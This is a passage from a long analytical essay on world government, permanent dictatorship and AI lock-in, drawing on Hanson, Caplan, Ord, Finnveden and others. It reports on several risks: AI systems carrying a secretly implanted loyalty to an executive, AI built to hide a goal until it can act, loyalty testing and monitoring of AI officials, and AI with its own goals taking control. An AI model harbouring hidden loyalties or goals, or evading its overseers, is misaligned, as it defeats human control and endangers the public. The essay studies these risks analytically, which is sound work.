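| A tenth | 0.1% | 8.7% |
| Half | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

Shared causes bring both columns closer to the 1 per cent risk of a single power. Even a small amount of sharing removes most of the extreme safety in the top row. But sharing doesn't change which arrangement is safer, except in the bottom row, where the two arrangements are equally safe.

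Many disasters fall between these extremes because they might or might not spread. Ten powers are safer than one if the chance that a disaster spreads to everyone is below about 1 in 10. With 50 powers, that chance must be below about 1 in 50. Dividing the world further therefore helps only if smaller powers have smaller disasters or are less likely to have them.

Hanson's argument is strong when the danger is folly, because a religious mania, a ruinous economic policy or a tyranny usually does most of its harm in one country. It is weak for an engineered plague, which would cross borders no matter who released it. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" case, where individuals can destroy cities, governments' ability to stop them matters more than the number of governments.

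The comparison also assumes that the world government faces the same 1 per cent risk as each of the ten powers. Its risk might be lower because it would fight no foreign wars, or higher because no neighbour could rescue its people. It would also have to keep avoiding collapse, whereas ten powers could resettle one another's ruins and continue almost indefinitely, provided their disasters did not spread.

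### Decay

Hanson has also worried that a world government might rot. Old companies and states often become rigid, but younger competitors can replace them. A reader of Overcoming Bias illustrated this with China and Europe in the fifteenth century. China's emperors ended the country's great ocean voyages in the 1430s, and no rival Chinese court could send ships instead. In Europe, Columbus could ask Spain to fund his voyage after Portugal turned him down.

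Decay might also free people from a world government, because one that can no longer enforce its rules may break up into several. The breakup would be most dangerous if people had come to depend on the world government by then. For example, a world authority that had collected the most dangerous weapons might lose control of them as it fell apart. Hanson doubts that a world government of any existing kind would last long, since governments seem to become less competent and less accountable as they get larger. This makes decay a less lasting danger than the next one he describes, a government stable enough to keep anyone from leaving Earth.

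### A ban on leaving the solar system

This fear comes from Hanson's work on the "great filter", his term for everything that stops dead matter from becoming an advanced civilization visible from far away. The observable universe has about 10^24 planets, but we see no such civilization, so the filter must be enormous. Hanson wants to know how much of it humanity still has to pass.

In *Two Types of Future Filters*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson divides possible future filters into disasters of too little coordination, such as wars, and disasters of too much, in which a powerful world government keeps life from spreading. Even a disaster that killed every human might not count as a filter, because he estimated that Earth could support life for another 1.5 billion years, which would leave time for something like humans to evolve again. When he wrote it, Hanson did not know whether more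 or less world government would be better.

In *Our Likely Future Filter*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson lists three alternatives to free space colonization: a catastrophe from which Earth never recovers, colonists kept under Earth's permanent control, and an entrenched government that stops colonists from leaving. By then he had decided that the last was the biggest remaining obstacle. World culture is merging and governments are growing in scale and ability, so he expects a world government that intervenes in more and more of life and gets better at suppressing dissent. Once innovation had run out, that government wouldn't need to be flexible and could survive by maintaining what it had.

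Such a government could have sensible-looking reasons for the ban. Overcoming Bias' *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* imagines one that already manages population growth, economic competition and changes in values. Independent colonies could undo all of this, and their success would lower the status of the officials at home. The government also could not easily control colonies many light years away. If it had 1,000 of them and each had a 0.1 per cent chance of ever breaking free, the chance that none did would be about 37 per cent, the same as for the 1,000 months. Even one escaped colony could found others, so the government might prefer to let nobody leave.

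Central control would also prevent the wasteful race in Hanson's 1998 model. He still prefers the colonists, whose many separate cultures could compete.

The weak point in Hanson's argument is that the ban on colonists leaving would have to last about half a billion years, which is how long he now thinks Earth can support advanced life. That would take a practically immortal government or a long series of governments that all agree. A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that ancient Egypt, the longest-lasting civilization, survived for only 3,000 to 4,000 years. If each world government lasted 3,000 years, there would be about 167,000 of them in half a billion years. For an even chance that none ever let colonists leave, each could have at most about a 1 in 240,000 chance of allowing it.

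Another reader saw a contradiction between Hanson's claim that a culture without competitors decays and his fear of a world culture that stays the same for half a billion years. Hanson replied that a stable government might appear only after civilization had risen and fallen many times. That makes the two claims consistent, but it also puts the danger far in the future and gives colonists many chances to leave before then.

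Some readers questioned whether anyone would want to colonize space. One noted that people haven't even colonized the deep ocean as insurance against asteroids. Another argued that a civilization could stay at home and be free and happy, while one that filled the galaxy might be neither. Hanson answered that anything people want to last has to be part of a package that helps its holders survive. This explains why good things must either be protected from competition or succeed in it, but it doesn't show that a happy civilization on one planet would be a failure. He also suggests that if any UFOs are alien craft, their makers probably live under a government of this kind.

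### The long reflection

Some philosophers think humanity should wait before settling space. They propose a "long reflection", in which people would first make existential risk very low and then spend a long time working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, suggests centuries or more, and William MacAskill has mentioned perhaps a million years.

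Hanson (2021), in the Overcoming Bias post *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that a long reflection would need a world government whether or not its supporters want one. Ord doesn't want the world to become one country with a single point of control, because it could turn totalitarian or lock in bad values. He guesses that a bare minimum of binding international rules would be safer. Hanson accepts that limited coordination might prevent a few exceptional dangers, such as nuclear war, but he argues that ordinary life is also full of irreversible change. Many people's similar small choices add up within a few decades to something extremely hard to undo. Nobody decided, for example, that cities all over the world should depend on cars. An authority that prevented such changes for centuries would have to be far more intrusive than one that only prevented wars and plagues.

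A supporter could reply that the rules need to ban only a few steps, such as launching colonists towards other stars or altering everyone's genes, while fashions, laws and cities keep changing. This more modest plan is better, but somebody would have to decide which steps were too dangerous, and Hanson already fears a ban on colonists.

He also thinks the reflection might never end. After centuries of public life centred on discussing values, many people would regard a static world as normal or even ideal. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, had already asked why anyone who could keep up a shared philosophical project for 10,000 years would want to stop. A rule requiring broad consensus would make stopping even harder. If 100 groups each had a veto and each was 95 per cent likely to agree to end the reflection, all of them would agree in only about 0.6 per cent of votes. If they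 voted every 25 years and their opinions varied independently each time, it would take about 2,900 years to reach an even chance of ending it. If the same few groups objected every time, the reflection would never end.

A majority vote or a fixed closing date would reduce this danger, but would let humanity act while many people still disagreed. The reflection could also end early if one country or group stopped obeying the rules. Hanson's objections that the plan is almost impossible and that it could last forever apply to different outcomes, so supporters have to worry about both.

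### Cultural drift

Since about 2024, Hanson has worried most about "cultural drift", harmful change in a culture's values when too few rival cultures remain for selection to correct it. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* outlines a talk he gave that year at the Manifest conference, where he said the problem scared him. He argued that competition between species matters more for adaptation than competition within a species, and that the same is true of cultures. There are now far fewer cultures, and most change happens inside them.

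In a passage quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Hanson describes hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures shrinking to a few hundred national ones and then to a single elite culture that dominates the world. Meanwhile activists push for large changes that mostly have nothing to do with survival. Health, wealth and peace let a culture survive serious mistakes.

Suppose 1 new custom in 20 is ruinous over the long run, though nobody can tell which one in advance. If 1,000 villages each try a different new custom, about 50 will decline and their neighbours can replace them. If the whole world adopts the same new custom, there is a 5 per cent chance that everyone declines. After 20 such changes, the chance that none was ruinous is about 36 per cent.

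Low fertility is one of Hanson's main examples. If each generation were two-thirds the size of the one before, eight billion people would fall to fewer than a million in 23 generations, or about 700 years. That probably wouldn't happen in a free world, because groups with large families, like the Hutterites in his 1994 essay, would become the majority long before then. On Overcoming Bias he calls differences in fertility the main form of selection that cultures still face, although it takes centuries to work. A world government could stop this selection by making high-fertility groups live like everyone else.

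But keeping many governments is not enough to solve the problem. Birth rates have fallen below the replacement level in South Korea, Italy, China and Iran, which have very different governments. For dangers like this, the world may already be close to the bottom row of the earlier table, where all ten powers fail for the same reason. Hanson's concern about culture weakens the case for relying on separate states, even though it gives him another reason to dislike a world government.

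One reader of Overcoming Bias doubted that cultures were merging, and suggested that global coordination might only change how they compete, much as nation states made the modern economy possible. Cultures could then compete for members instead of land. If selection needs cultures to fail, Hanson's remedy also means suffering for the people in them. He seems aware of this, and wrote in October 2026 that civilizations might keep falling and rising indefinitely unless people found ways to adapt without mass death and fragmentation.

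### A competent government with the wrong goal

Hanson had hoped that futarchy, in which people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies, might be one way to stop the decline. A large government that adopted it could set itself a long-term goal, such as reaching the stars, that it could not achieve if civilization collapsed. But in *Beware Competent World Govt*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he admits that he missed the most worrying possibility.

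Suppose a world futarchy aims to keep its residents satisfied for the next 50 years, and someone proposes a ban on space colonies. Traders would bet on average satisfaction with the ban and without it, and bets on the rejected option would be void. If the prices predicted a score of 7.1 out of 10 with the ban and 7.0 without it, the government would adopt the ban. This could happen even if every trader privately believed the ban would doom humanity in 10,000 years, because they would be betting only on satisfaction over the next 50.

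Futarchy might also make a world government competent enough to last. If the government's goal were to last as long as possible while pleasing its residents, it might prevent rivals from appearing and let the population shrink comfortably to nothing. In his 2018 reply to Bostrom, Hanson wanted better decision-making before stronger government. His later warning implies that better decision-making is safe only if the government's goal is also good.

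Voters could change futarchy's goal if they noticed the problem, but cultural drift would already have changed what they wanted. A reader of the post suggested that large populations tend to agree on stability, comfort and avoiding risk, so futarchy would pursue those. Another doubted that a world government was coming, because the United Nations, the World Trade Organization, NATO and the European Union seemed to be getting weaker.

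A third reader asked why Hanson feared a competent world government with bad goals but was so calm about a superintelligent AI with bad goals, which might well set one up. Hanson answered that he sees many risks common to all our descendants but few specific to AI. This explains why he is calm about AI in particular, but he thereby concedes that AI could bring about the outcome he fears.

### The case that world governance would lower the risk

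Hanson's arguments concern what a world government might do over thousands or millions of years. In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) argue the opposite about the coming centuries. They defend the "time of perils" hypothesis that the risk of human extinction is unusually high now but will fall permanently to a very low level if humanity survives a few more centuries.

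They expect the fall in risk to come from a "world system of governance", a set of institutions that makes war between states much less likely, settles disputes with an authority that states accept as legitimate, and makes cooperation much easier. It could be a world state or a close union of separate ones. Such a system would reduce wars between great powers, the only wars they think likely to cause an extinction-level nuclear winter. It would also end arms races that lead governments to take terrible risks in peacetime. The Soviet Union, for example, built a programme that could produce up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox, and it accidentally released anthrax in 1979. Countries that trusted one another could also cooperate on projects such as asteroid deflection, which would otherwise worry them because the same technology could steer an asteroid towards Earth.

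The ten-power comparison handles war worst of all the dangers, because it assigns each power a separate risk, while wars happen between powers. Ten powers form 45 pairs. If each pair had a 0.1 per cent chance per century of a war that killed everyone, the total risk would be about 4.4 per cent, even if none of the ten ever failed on its own.

Jebari and Adler use three schools of international relations theory to argue that a world system is likely to emerge. Some realists think nuclear weapons make separate states too dangerous to last. Wendt thinks people's struggle for recognition as equals will eventually lead to a world state that can guarantee that recognition. Liberals expect trade, international institutions and democracy to reinforce one another. Trade grew from about 25 per cent of world output in 1972 to about 63 per cent in 2022, but the newest institution among their examples,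 the International Criminal Court, dates from 2002. Other realists, such as John Mearsheimer, expect states to keep competing whatever institutions they build.

The philosopher David Thorstad argued that a world state would value human survival only about 20 times as much as the United States does, because Americans are about 4 per cent of humanity. Jebari and Adler reply that the main benefit comes from removing the causes of war and distrust, which doesn't depend on how much the government values survival. They also answer the objections that a world system might be unstable, come too late, or be impossible on a planet with such wide oceans. They don't consider whether it might become a tyranny, decay or ban expansion. Their hypothesis requires the system to be very stable, and Hanson fears such a system because of its stability.

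One version of Jebari and Adler's proposal would answer part of Hanson's objection. Deudney favours a union in which several separate authorities must agree before anyone can use the most destructive weapons. If there were five authorities, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance per century of wanting to use the weapons for collective suicide, the chance of all five wanting to in the same century would be 1 in 10 billion. Jebari and Adler treat this union and a centralized world state as much the same for reducing extinction risk, but the difference is important to Hanson's argument because only the centralized state has a single decision-maker. The five authorities would still be vulnerable to cultural drift if their members came from the same elite.

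The greater the risk to humanity without a world system, the more danger the system could itself add and still be worthwhile. Ord puts the risk of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at 1 in 6. Jebari and Adler calculate that if this risk stayed constant, it would reach 84 per cent over 1,000 years. If a world system cut the risk from 1 in 6 to 1 in 60 a century, it would improve humanity's chances as long as its own dangers, such as collective suicide or lasting tyranny, stayed below about 15 per cent a century. If the risk without it were only 1 per cent a century and the system also removed nine-tenths of that, the limit would be about 0.9 per cent.

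The system would also have to be in place before a catastrophe happened. Wendt guesses that a world state will take about 200 years to form. At Ord's rate, the chance of a catastrophe before then would be about 31 per cent.

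## Could AI keep a dictatorship in power for good? The debate since 2020

Caplan and Hanson wrote mostly about world governments that might be centuries away. Since 2020, researchers on existential risk have asked whether AI could, perhaps within decades, let a dictator keep power indefinitely without countries gradually uniting first. They accept much of Caplan's account of why totalitarian regimes ended, including the succession problem, but they think AI could remove most of those causes. Some of their reasons also weaken his case that a divided world is safe.

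### Dystopia as an existential risk

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord counts an "unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. He divides these dystopias into three types according to who wants them. Competition might produce a world that nobody wants, as in Alexander's story of the fish farms. A small group might force its rule on everyone else, as Caplan fears. Or most people might want a world that wastes humanity's potential, as in Hanson's example of a popular government that bans space colonies.

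Caplan judged a tyranny by whether it lasted 1,000 years. Ord, in a passage quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, judges it by humanity's prospects when it ends. He considers it an existential catastrophe if humanity is then much more likely to die out or collapse than to recover, and only a dark age if humanity's prospects are intact. By Ord's test, a 200-year tyranny that ended in extinction could be an existential catastrophe, even though a 1,000-year one that people recovered from would not be.

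Ord thinks AI could make a regime far more stable by monitoring public places and the internet in detail. He also says encrypted messages help a regime's opponents, and that the two effects might balance. He therefore calls an enforced dystopia a realistic possibility but doesn't claim it is likely.

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that could do the most good, thought in its older profile of the problem that Caplan's 5 per cent was much too high because few long-lasting regimes would be truly perpetual. This objection only partly applies, because Caplan's figure was for regimes that last at least 1,000 years. In a fuller profile, 80,000 Hours puts the risk at below 1 per cent over roughly the next century, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. That is not necessarily lower than Caplan's estimate, which averages only about half a per cent per century.

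The total of below 1 per cent depends heavily on 80,000 Hours's guess that a dictator would have a 5 per cent chance of success if the technology existed and he tried to make his rule permanent. Together, the two figures imply a chance below 20 per cent that anyone gets as far as trying. If an attempt had an even chance of success instead, the total could be as high as 10 per cent. 80,000 Hours admits that its 5 per cent could be much too low or too high. It also says the figure is low partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist, so the figure would become less accurate if people relaxed after reading it.

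### How AI could preserve a ruler's goals

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, make the most detailed case that permanent rule is possible. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do all the relevant tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that AGI would let people build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goals for at least millions of years, but say little about how likely anyone is to do it.

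The institution would first need a record of its goals. Writing preserves very little of what a person thought, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem that new technology has created. A ruler could instead leave behind an emulation of his brain, or an AI that had questioned him about many difficult cases.

Computers can keep such a record intact by storing several copies and correcting any that disagree with the majority. Suppose each copy of a binary digit has a 1 per cent chance of changing between checks. With three copies, the chance that most of them change is about 1 in 3,400. With nine copies it is about 1 in 80 million, and with 21 it is about 1 in 30 million billion. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, so they would have to be stored far enough apart that no single earthquake or meteor could destroy them all.

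A perfect record of the goals does not settle what they require in a new situation. AI officials would have to keep learning about the world, and what they learned might change their values, as it does with human officials. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could start fresh copies of the original mind whenever a hard decision arose. Each copy could hear the evidence in a different order before the copies discussed it and voted. The institution could also frequently reset the AI systems that did everyday work, and have copies that had learned less supervise those that had learned more.

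The regime could also test the AI systems' loyalty. Testers could put a system through a simulated crisis in which it had a chance to join a plot, then inspect its internal computations. They would suspect any system that was trying to work out whether the crisis was real. Caplan imagined brain scans screening party candidates for loyalty, and these tests would screen every official in the same way. The fresh copies would in effect let a regime appoint its founder again and again, and a fresh copy of Stalin presumably would not denounce Stalin as Khrushchev did.

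Voting among AI copies removes random errors but does little about errors they all share. If a new argument turned one copy against the regime, it might turn all of them. Finnveden and colleagues answer that a cautious institution could keep its AI systems away from such arguments, or even halt all progress in philosophy and technology. Caplan had also thought that a totalitarian world state could safely stagnate. But the institution would have to recognize a dangerous argument before too many copies had heard it. If it halted technology too early, it might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

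The least certain step is making AI pursue the chosen goals, which researchers call the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved it, but they think a dictator would need to solve only an easier version. His AI would not have to be much more capable than a human, and without serious rivals he could accept very slow and expensive checks. If nobody solves the problem, they expect AI systems with other goals to take control. The dictator's plan would then fail without making his subjects any freer.

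Finnveden and colleagues give long life less weight than Caplan did. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people stopped ageing. Unlike longer life, loyal AI might also prevent coups and revolts.

A ruler could make his position safe for a few decades and use that time to make it safer, without having to plan for eternity from the start. He might do this just to survive, because AI could speed up invention and politics so much that a person would live through great upheaval in a single year. Finnveden and colleagues quote Hanson's own warning in *The Age of Em* that humans' property might be safe only while the em civilization stayed stable.

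### Ruling without soldiers or officials

Dictators need people to fight for them, carry out their orders and keep the economy running. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could end this dependence, even in an established democracy. Hitler could not replace the officials who obstructed his order to destroy German industry, but a ruler with AI officials and robot soldiers could replace anyone who refused.

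Suppose a coup needs 20 military commanders, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. Twenty copies of one AI system would probably all obey or all refuse. If its developers had trained it to put the president's orders first, the coup would almost certainly go ahead. But if they had successfully trained it to obey the law, it would be a much more reliable check than the human commanders. Davidson and colleagues therefore want AI developers to train their systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups.

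They describe several ways in which a small group could get the loyalty it needed. A head of state could openly demand that military AI put his commands first. The chief executive of an AI company could secretly tell the company's AI researchers to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of systems. Each generation could pass the loyalty to the next, until it reached the robots the company sold to the army. Researchers have already built AI systems that hide a goal until they can act on it, though only as demonstrations.

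A few executives or officials could also keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy and break into other people's computers. Davidson and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that by 2030 the largest AI company might be able to run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of a human-level system. The plotters might not need to defeat a whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the fight. Afterwards the new ruler could replace even the people who had helped him.

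Caplan expected a lasting tyranny to begin with a radical movement or a slow union of states, but a coup of this kind would need neither. The argument is still almost entirely theoretical. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds it convincing but says there has been little empirical work on it. The argument also depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in the relevant fields, and on robots that can fully replace soldiers.

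The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a slower route to a similar result. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), he argues that if AI did the work and the fighting, the rich and powerful would have reason to undo reforms such as public education. He presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar argument about the incentives of the rich and powerful.

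### Surveillance and the example of freer countries

Caplan thought better surveillance would add little to a totalitarian regime's stability, because the threat came from hidden sceptics at the top. East Germany is evidence for his view. In 1989 its secret police had about 90,000 staff and perhaps 180,000 informers, together about one for every 60 people. The regime still fell that autumn, after two decisions that more cameras would not have changed: Gorbachev declined to send troops to save it, and its own forces held back from shooting at a huge demonstration in Leipzig.

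With AI, though, the watchers no longer have to be people. A small group with few supporters could run a police state that once needed hundreds of thousands of willing helpers. In 2022, Finnveden and colleagues estimated that renting computer chips about as powerful as a human brain cost $10 an hour. At that price, an AI watcher for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times world output. But they cite evidence that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. If it fell tenfold each decade, a watcher would cost about $88 a year after 30 years, less than Bostrom's $140 "freedom tag".

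Some writers doubt that a regime with loyal AI would need to watch everyone closely. It would have to stop people from creating a rival power, escaping into space, or building weapons that could destroy it everywhere at once. It could probably let them say what they liked, because it would have no human supporters for them to win over. This partly agrees with Caplan about surveillance, but it is little comfort, because soldiers who would never refuse to shoot would help such a regime more than surveillance would.

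Caplan's idea that contact with freer countries undermines a regime's elite also depends on officials being human. Unlike Tae Yongho, the North Korean diplomat who defected for his children's sake, an AI diplomat would have no children, and its government could reset it after every posting abroad. A regime with such officials could borrow foreign ideas without exposing its future leaders to foreign life, and so escape the dilemma that Caplan thought would weaken an isolated tyranny.

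Foreign countries could still defeat an AI dictatorship or frighten it into changing. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of Japan, which had almost completely given up guns during its long isolation and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Separate countries would therefore offer some protection, but it would come much more from their strength than from the example they set, which matters most in Caplan's argument.

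### Whether a first mover could keep its lead

Caplan dismissed Bostrom's suggestion that one country might use a breakthrough to subjugate the world, because he expected the technology to spread too quickly. The early nuclear age fits his view. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to rule the world. The Soviet Union ended the monopoly with help from spies.

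AI has so far spread faster than the atomic bomb did. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that anyone could download. On many mathematics and programming tests, it did about as well as the reasoning model OpenAI had first shown to the public four months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute found that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 4.2 months. By this rough measure, a leader four months ahead would have AI that could complete tasks about twice as long as its rivals' AI could, a useful advantage but hardly enough to conquer the world.

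This evidence has two weaknesses as support for Caplan. Companies' public releases don't show how far ahead their private systems are, and a group planning to seize power would have a strong reason to keep its best system private. The value of a lead also depends on how fast AI is improving. Davidson and colleagues expect progress to accelerate once AI systems can do AI research better than people can. If the doubling time for task length fell to two weeks, a system four months ahead could complete tasks about 400 times as long. Task length doesn't measure military power, but a gap that large would make Caplan's confidence hard to justify.

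Rivals may also know how to build something but lack the means. A rival might copy an AI company's methods in a week and still need years to build the factories that make its chips. The same is true of rockets, because modern communications would do little to help rivals build launch pads. In notes for a podcast, Forethought, a research organization, says that SpaceX's Starship could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's space launch capacity. The speakers discuss whether the country could then shut its rivals out. Carvalho likewise thinks the concentration of economic power will depend on how easily and cheaply competitors can catch up with the leading AI companies.

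Even if Caplan is right about first movers, that may be less reassuring than he thought, because a technology that spreads quickly will also reach dictators. V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, classifies about half of the world's countries as autocratic, according to 80,000 Hours. If AI can make a government permanent and every government soon gets it, the world could end up with dozens of permanent dictatorships and no world government. Davidson and colleagues note that other countries could stop a regime that controlled only one state from locking in its rule. But they add that governments might sign treaties not to interfere with one another, and then lock in the treaties.

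### Caplan's own bet on AI

Caplan himself doubts that AI will do anything dramatic soon. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, expects something extreme but can't say whether it will be good or bad. Under their bet, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, the world economy is at least four times its 2024 size or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000.

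Caplan is risking $5,000 to win $1,000, so the bet is good for him if he thinks the chance of either extreme is below one in six. To quadruple in 20 years, the world economy would have to grow about 7.2 per cent a year, more than twice its usual rate. The bet does not test his views on tyranny, since a dictator could use AI to secure his rule while the economy grew at 3 per cent. Slow progress would not rule out the danger he estimated either, because his estimate covers 1,000 years and he expects AI to take only decades.

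### The same danger on both sides of the argument

People who fear an AI dictatorship disagree about whether central control would prevent it or cause it. 80,000 Hours suggests that countries might eventually set up shared institutions that could monitor where developers are building advanced AI and shut systems down remotely. This could keep the technology away from dictators. But 80,000 Hours agrees with Caplan that a totalitarian group might capture such institutions, and says it does not know how to balance the two dangers.

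Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, advise governments to avoid putting all advanced AI development into one central project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. They also recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that rules prevent any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. Spreading access carries its own risk, since a system that helps a parliament monitor a president might also help someone design a plague. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards while seizing power.

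Finnveden and colleagues observe that if cheap weapons of mass destruction appeared, every civilization that wanted to survive might need extensive surveillance. A permanent dictator could use the same system, a danger Bostrom called "turnkey totalitarianism". But Finnveden and colleagues also think some permanence may be good. People might want to make basic rights, elections or a ban on certain weapons last, and some stability may be needed to stop someone else from locking in something worse. One of their examples is a libertarian group that sets up very long-lasting limits on interference with individual freedom. An institution that could enforce those limits everywhere, and that nobody could overthrow, would fit Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

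### Whether liberal institutions could prevent it

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue in *Liberalism Forever* (2026) that this debate pays too much attention to technology and too little to institutions. They defend markets and democracy as the best way to govern even the far future. They point out that *AGI and Lock-in* assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, and that no such institution has ever existed. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights all exist partly to prevent one. They see no reason why the many groups in a free society would agree to create such an institution.

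Finnveden and colleagues had suggested that groups that distrust one another could jointly build AI systems to enforce a compromise forever. Goldstein and Salib reply that people can already bind themselves through contracts and laws for whatever period they choose, and that few would prefer to do so forever. This is a good answer to the idea that most of the world might agree to a permanent authority, but a weaker one to the threat of a coup, because the plotters would not ask anyone to agree.

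Goldstein and Salib think rulers will still have someone to fear. If Bostrom is right that destructive weapons may become cheap, ordinary citizens may be able to threaten the state. AI agents may also have goals of their own, and a leader might have to share wealth with them to keep their support. Either would restrain a dictator, but a ruler afraid of homemade bombs has a strong reason to watch everyone, and AI agents that bargained for themselves might ignore the human population.

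Goldstein and Salib also use a theory of why democracies treat people better. A leader has to satisfy the group whose support keeps him in power. If he has $1 billion to spend and needs 1,000 supporters, he can give each of them $1 million. If he needs 10 million voters, he can give each only $100, so he does better to spend the money on something like clean air that is worth $200 to each of them. They expect the same incentives to operate in a world full of AI. But under the same theory, a ruler who needed no supporters because he had loyal AI would have no reason to provide either the payments or the clean air.

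Much therefore depends on who controls the AI. Goldstein and Salib argue that if citizens own it and pay taxes on what it earns, the government will still need their cooperation. If one private company owned all of it, voters could elect a government that took over the company or shared out its profits. That would work only if the government could enforce its decision, and Davidson and colleagues worry about a company whose systems already run the army.

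Goldstein and Salib use a hypothetical comparison to answer people who might welcome a permanent ruler with good values. Suppose a small, well-meaning group has a 20 per cent chance of seizing power and producing a future half as good as the best possible one, and that failure produces nothing of value. The expected result is 10 per cent of the best possible future. If liberal institutions are certain to achieve 45 per cent, they are much better, and the group would need a chance of success above 90 per cent to justify trying. Someone who expected liberal institutions to achieve only 5 per cent would need a chance just above 10 per cent, so the comparison is unlikely to deter anyone convinced that democracy is failing.

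## Free-market replies to calls for an AI pause and treaties, 2023 to 2026

Until 2023, the dispute over singletons was mostly about authorities that nobody was trying to create. Then scientists, investors and eventually US senators began asking governments to stop or slow AI development. The best-known free-market replies came from the economists Hanson and his George Mason colleague Tyler Cowen, the policy analysts Adam Thierer and Dean Ball, and the investor Peter Thiel. Cowen and Thierer doubted that countries would agree to a pause, while Thiel fears that they will agree to much more than a pause.

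### What the advocates proposed

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technology, published an open letter to AI companies. It asked them to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Reason's *Is It Time To Hit 'Pause' on Artificial Intelligence Research?* reports that over 27,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter called for governments to impose the pause if the companies would not agree quickly, but it did not propose a world authority.

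Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares went much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligent AI built with methods like today's would kill everyone, and they want a worldwide treaty to prevent its development. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) describes a draft treaty based on work at Yudkowsky and Soares's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under the draft, an international body would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict research. Scher concedes that inspectors would struggle to tell dangerous AI work from harmless work.

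Some country might cheat on the treaty. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that a reckless leader might gamble on a technology with a 95 per cent chance of bringing great power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They think the true odds are so much worse that a leader who understood them would have no reason to cheat. But leaders act on the odds they believe, and many experts put the risk closer to 5 per cent. The treaty would therefore need strong enforcement unless Yudkowsky and Soares first convinced leaders that the odds are much worse.

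The calls multiplied in 2026. Miotti (2026) published *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* in June. In July the AI Futures Project, a research group, published a plan for the United States and China to pause advanced AI research together for a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compared parts of it to a fairy tale, because the plan needs world leaders to set aside politics and greed. Also in July, thousands of AI company employees signed a letter asking Washington to support international work on ways to "pace the frontier". Senator Bernie Sanders backed a bill to ban building more AI computing power in the United States.

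By September, the heads of the AI companies had joined the calls for a slowdown. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who wrote that no company had solved AI alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. A few days later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in three steps: independent safety reviewers inside each company, common standards for companies in democratic countries, and eventually global agreements. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China.

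Companies that want to slow down face the same problem as the two countries in the arms race described at the start. A company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it since 2025 to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without similar protections.

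Governments have so far agreed to very little. Axios reported that on 25 September the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Four days later Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as self-policing. Neither agreement limits what anyone may build.

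### Cowen on radical uncertainty

Cowen replied to fears about AI in a March 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He writes that most living Americans have known only a world in which their country is dominant and technology never changes life radically. He expects AI to change life radically, and thinks American dominance is under strain too.

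Cowen argues that nobody can foresee the results of a change like AI, just as nobody in Gutenberg's time could foresee what printing would do. Printing made modern science possible and also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, but few people would give it up. Cowen therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every detailed prediction about AI, including extinction, as a distant possibility. He thinks people who argue about the subject for a long time tend to become too pessimistic, because it is much easier to describe how a society could be destroyed than how it would adapt.

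Cowen says the old stability is ending anyway, so Americans can either go ahead with AI and get something in return for the upheaval, or wait and let China shape the technology. He doesn't believe an international agreement is possible, because countries can't even revive the World Trade Organization, make the UN work or stop the war in Ukraine. He does support research on making AI safe, and has funded some of it through his grant programme.

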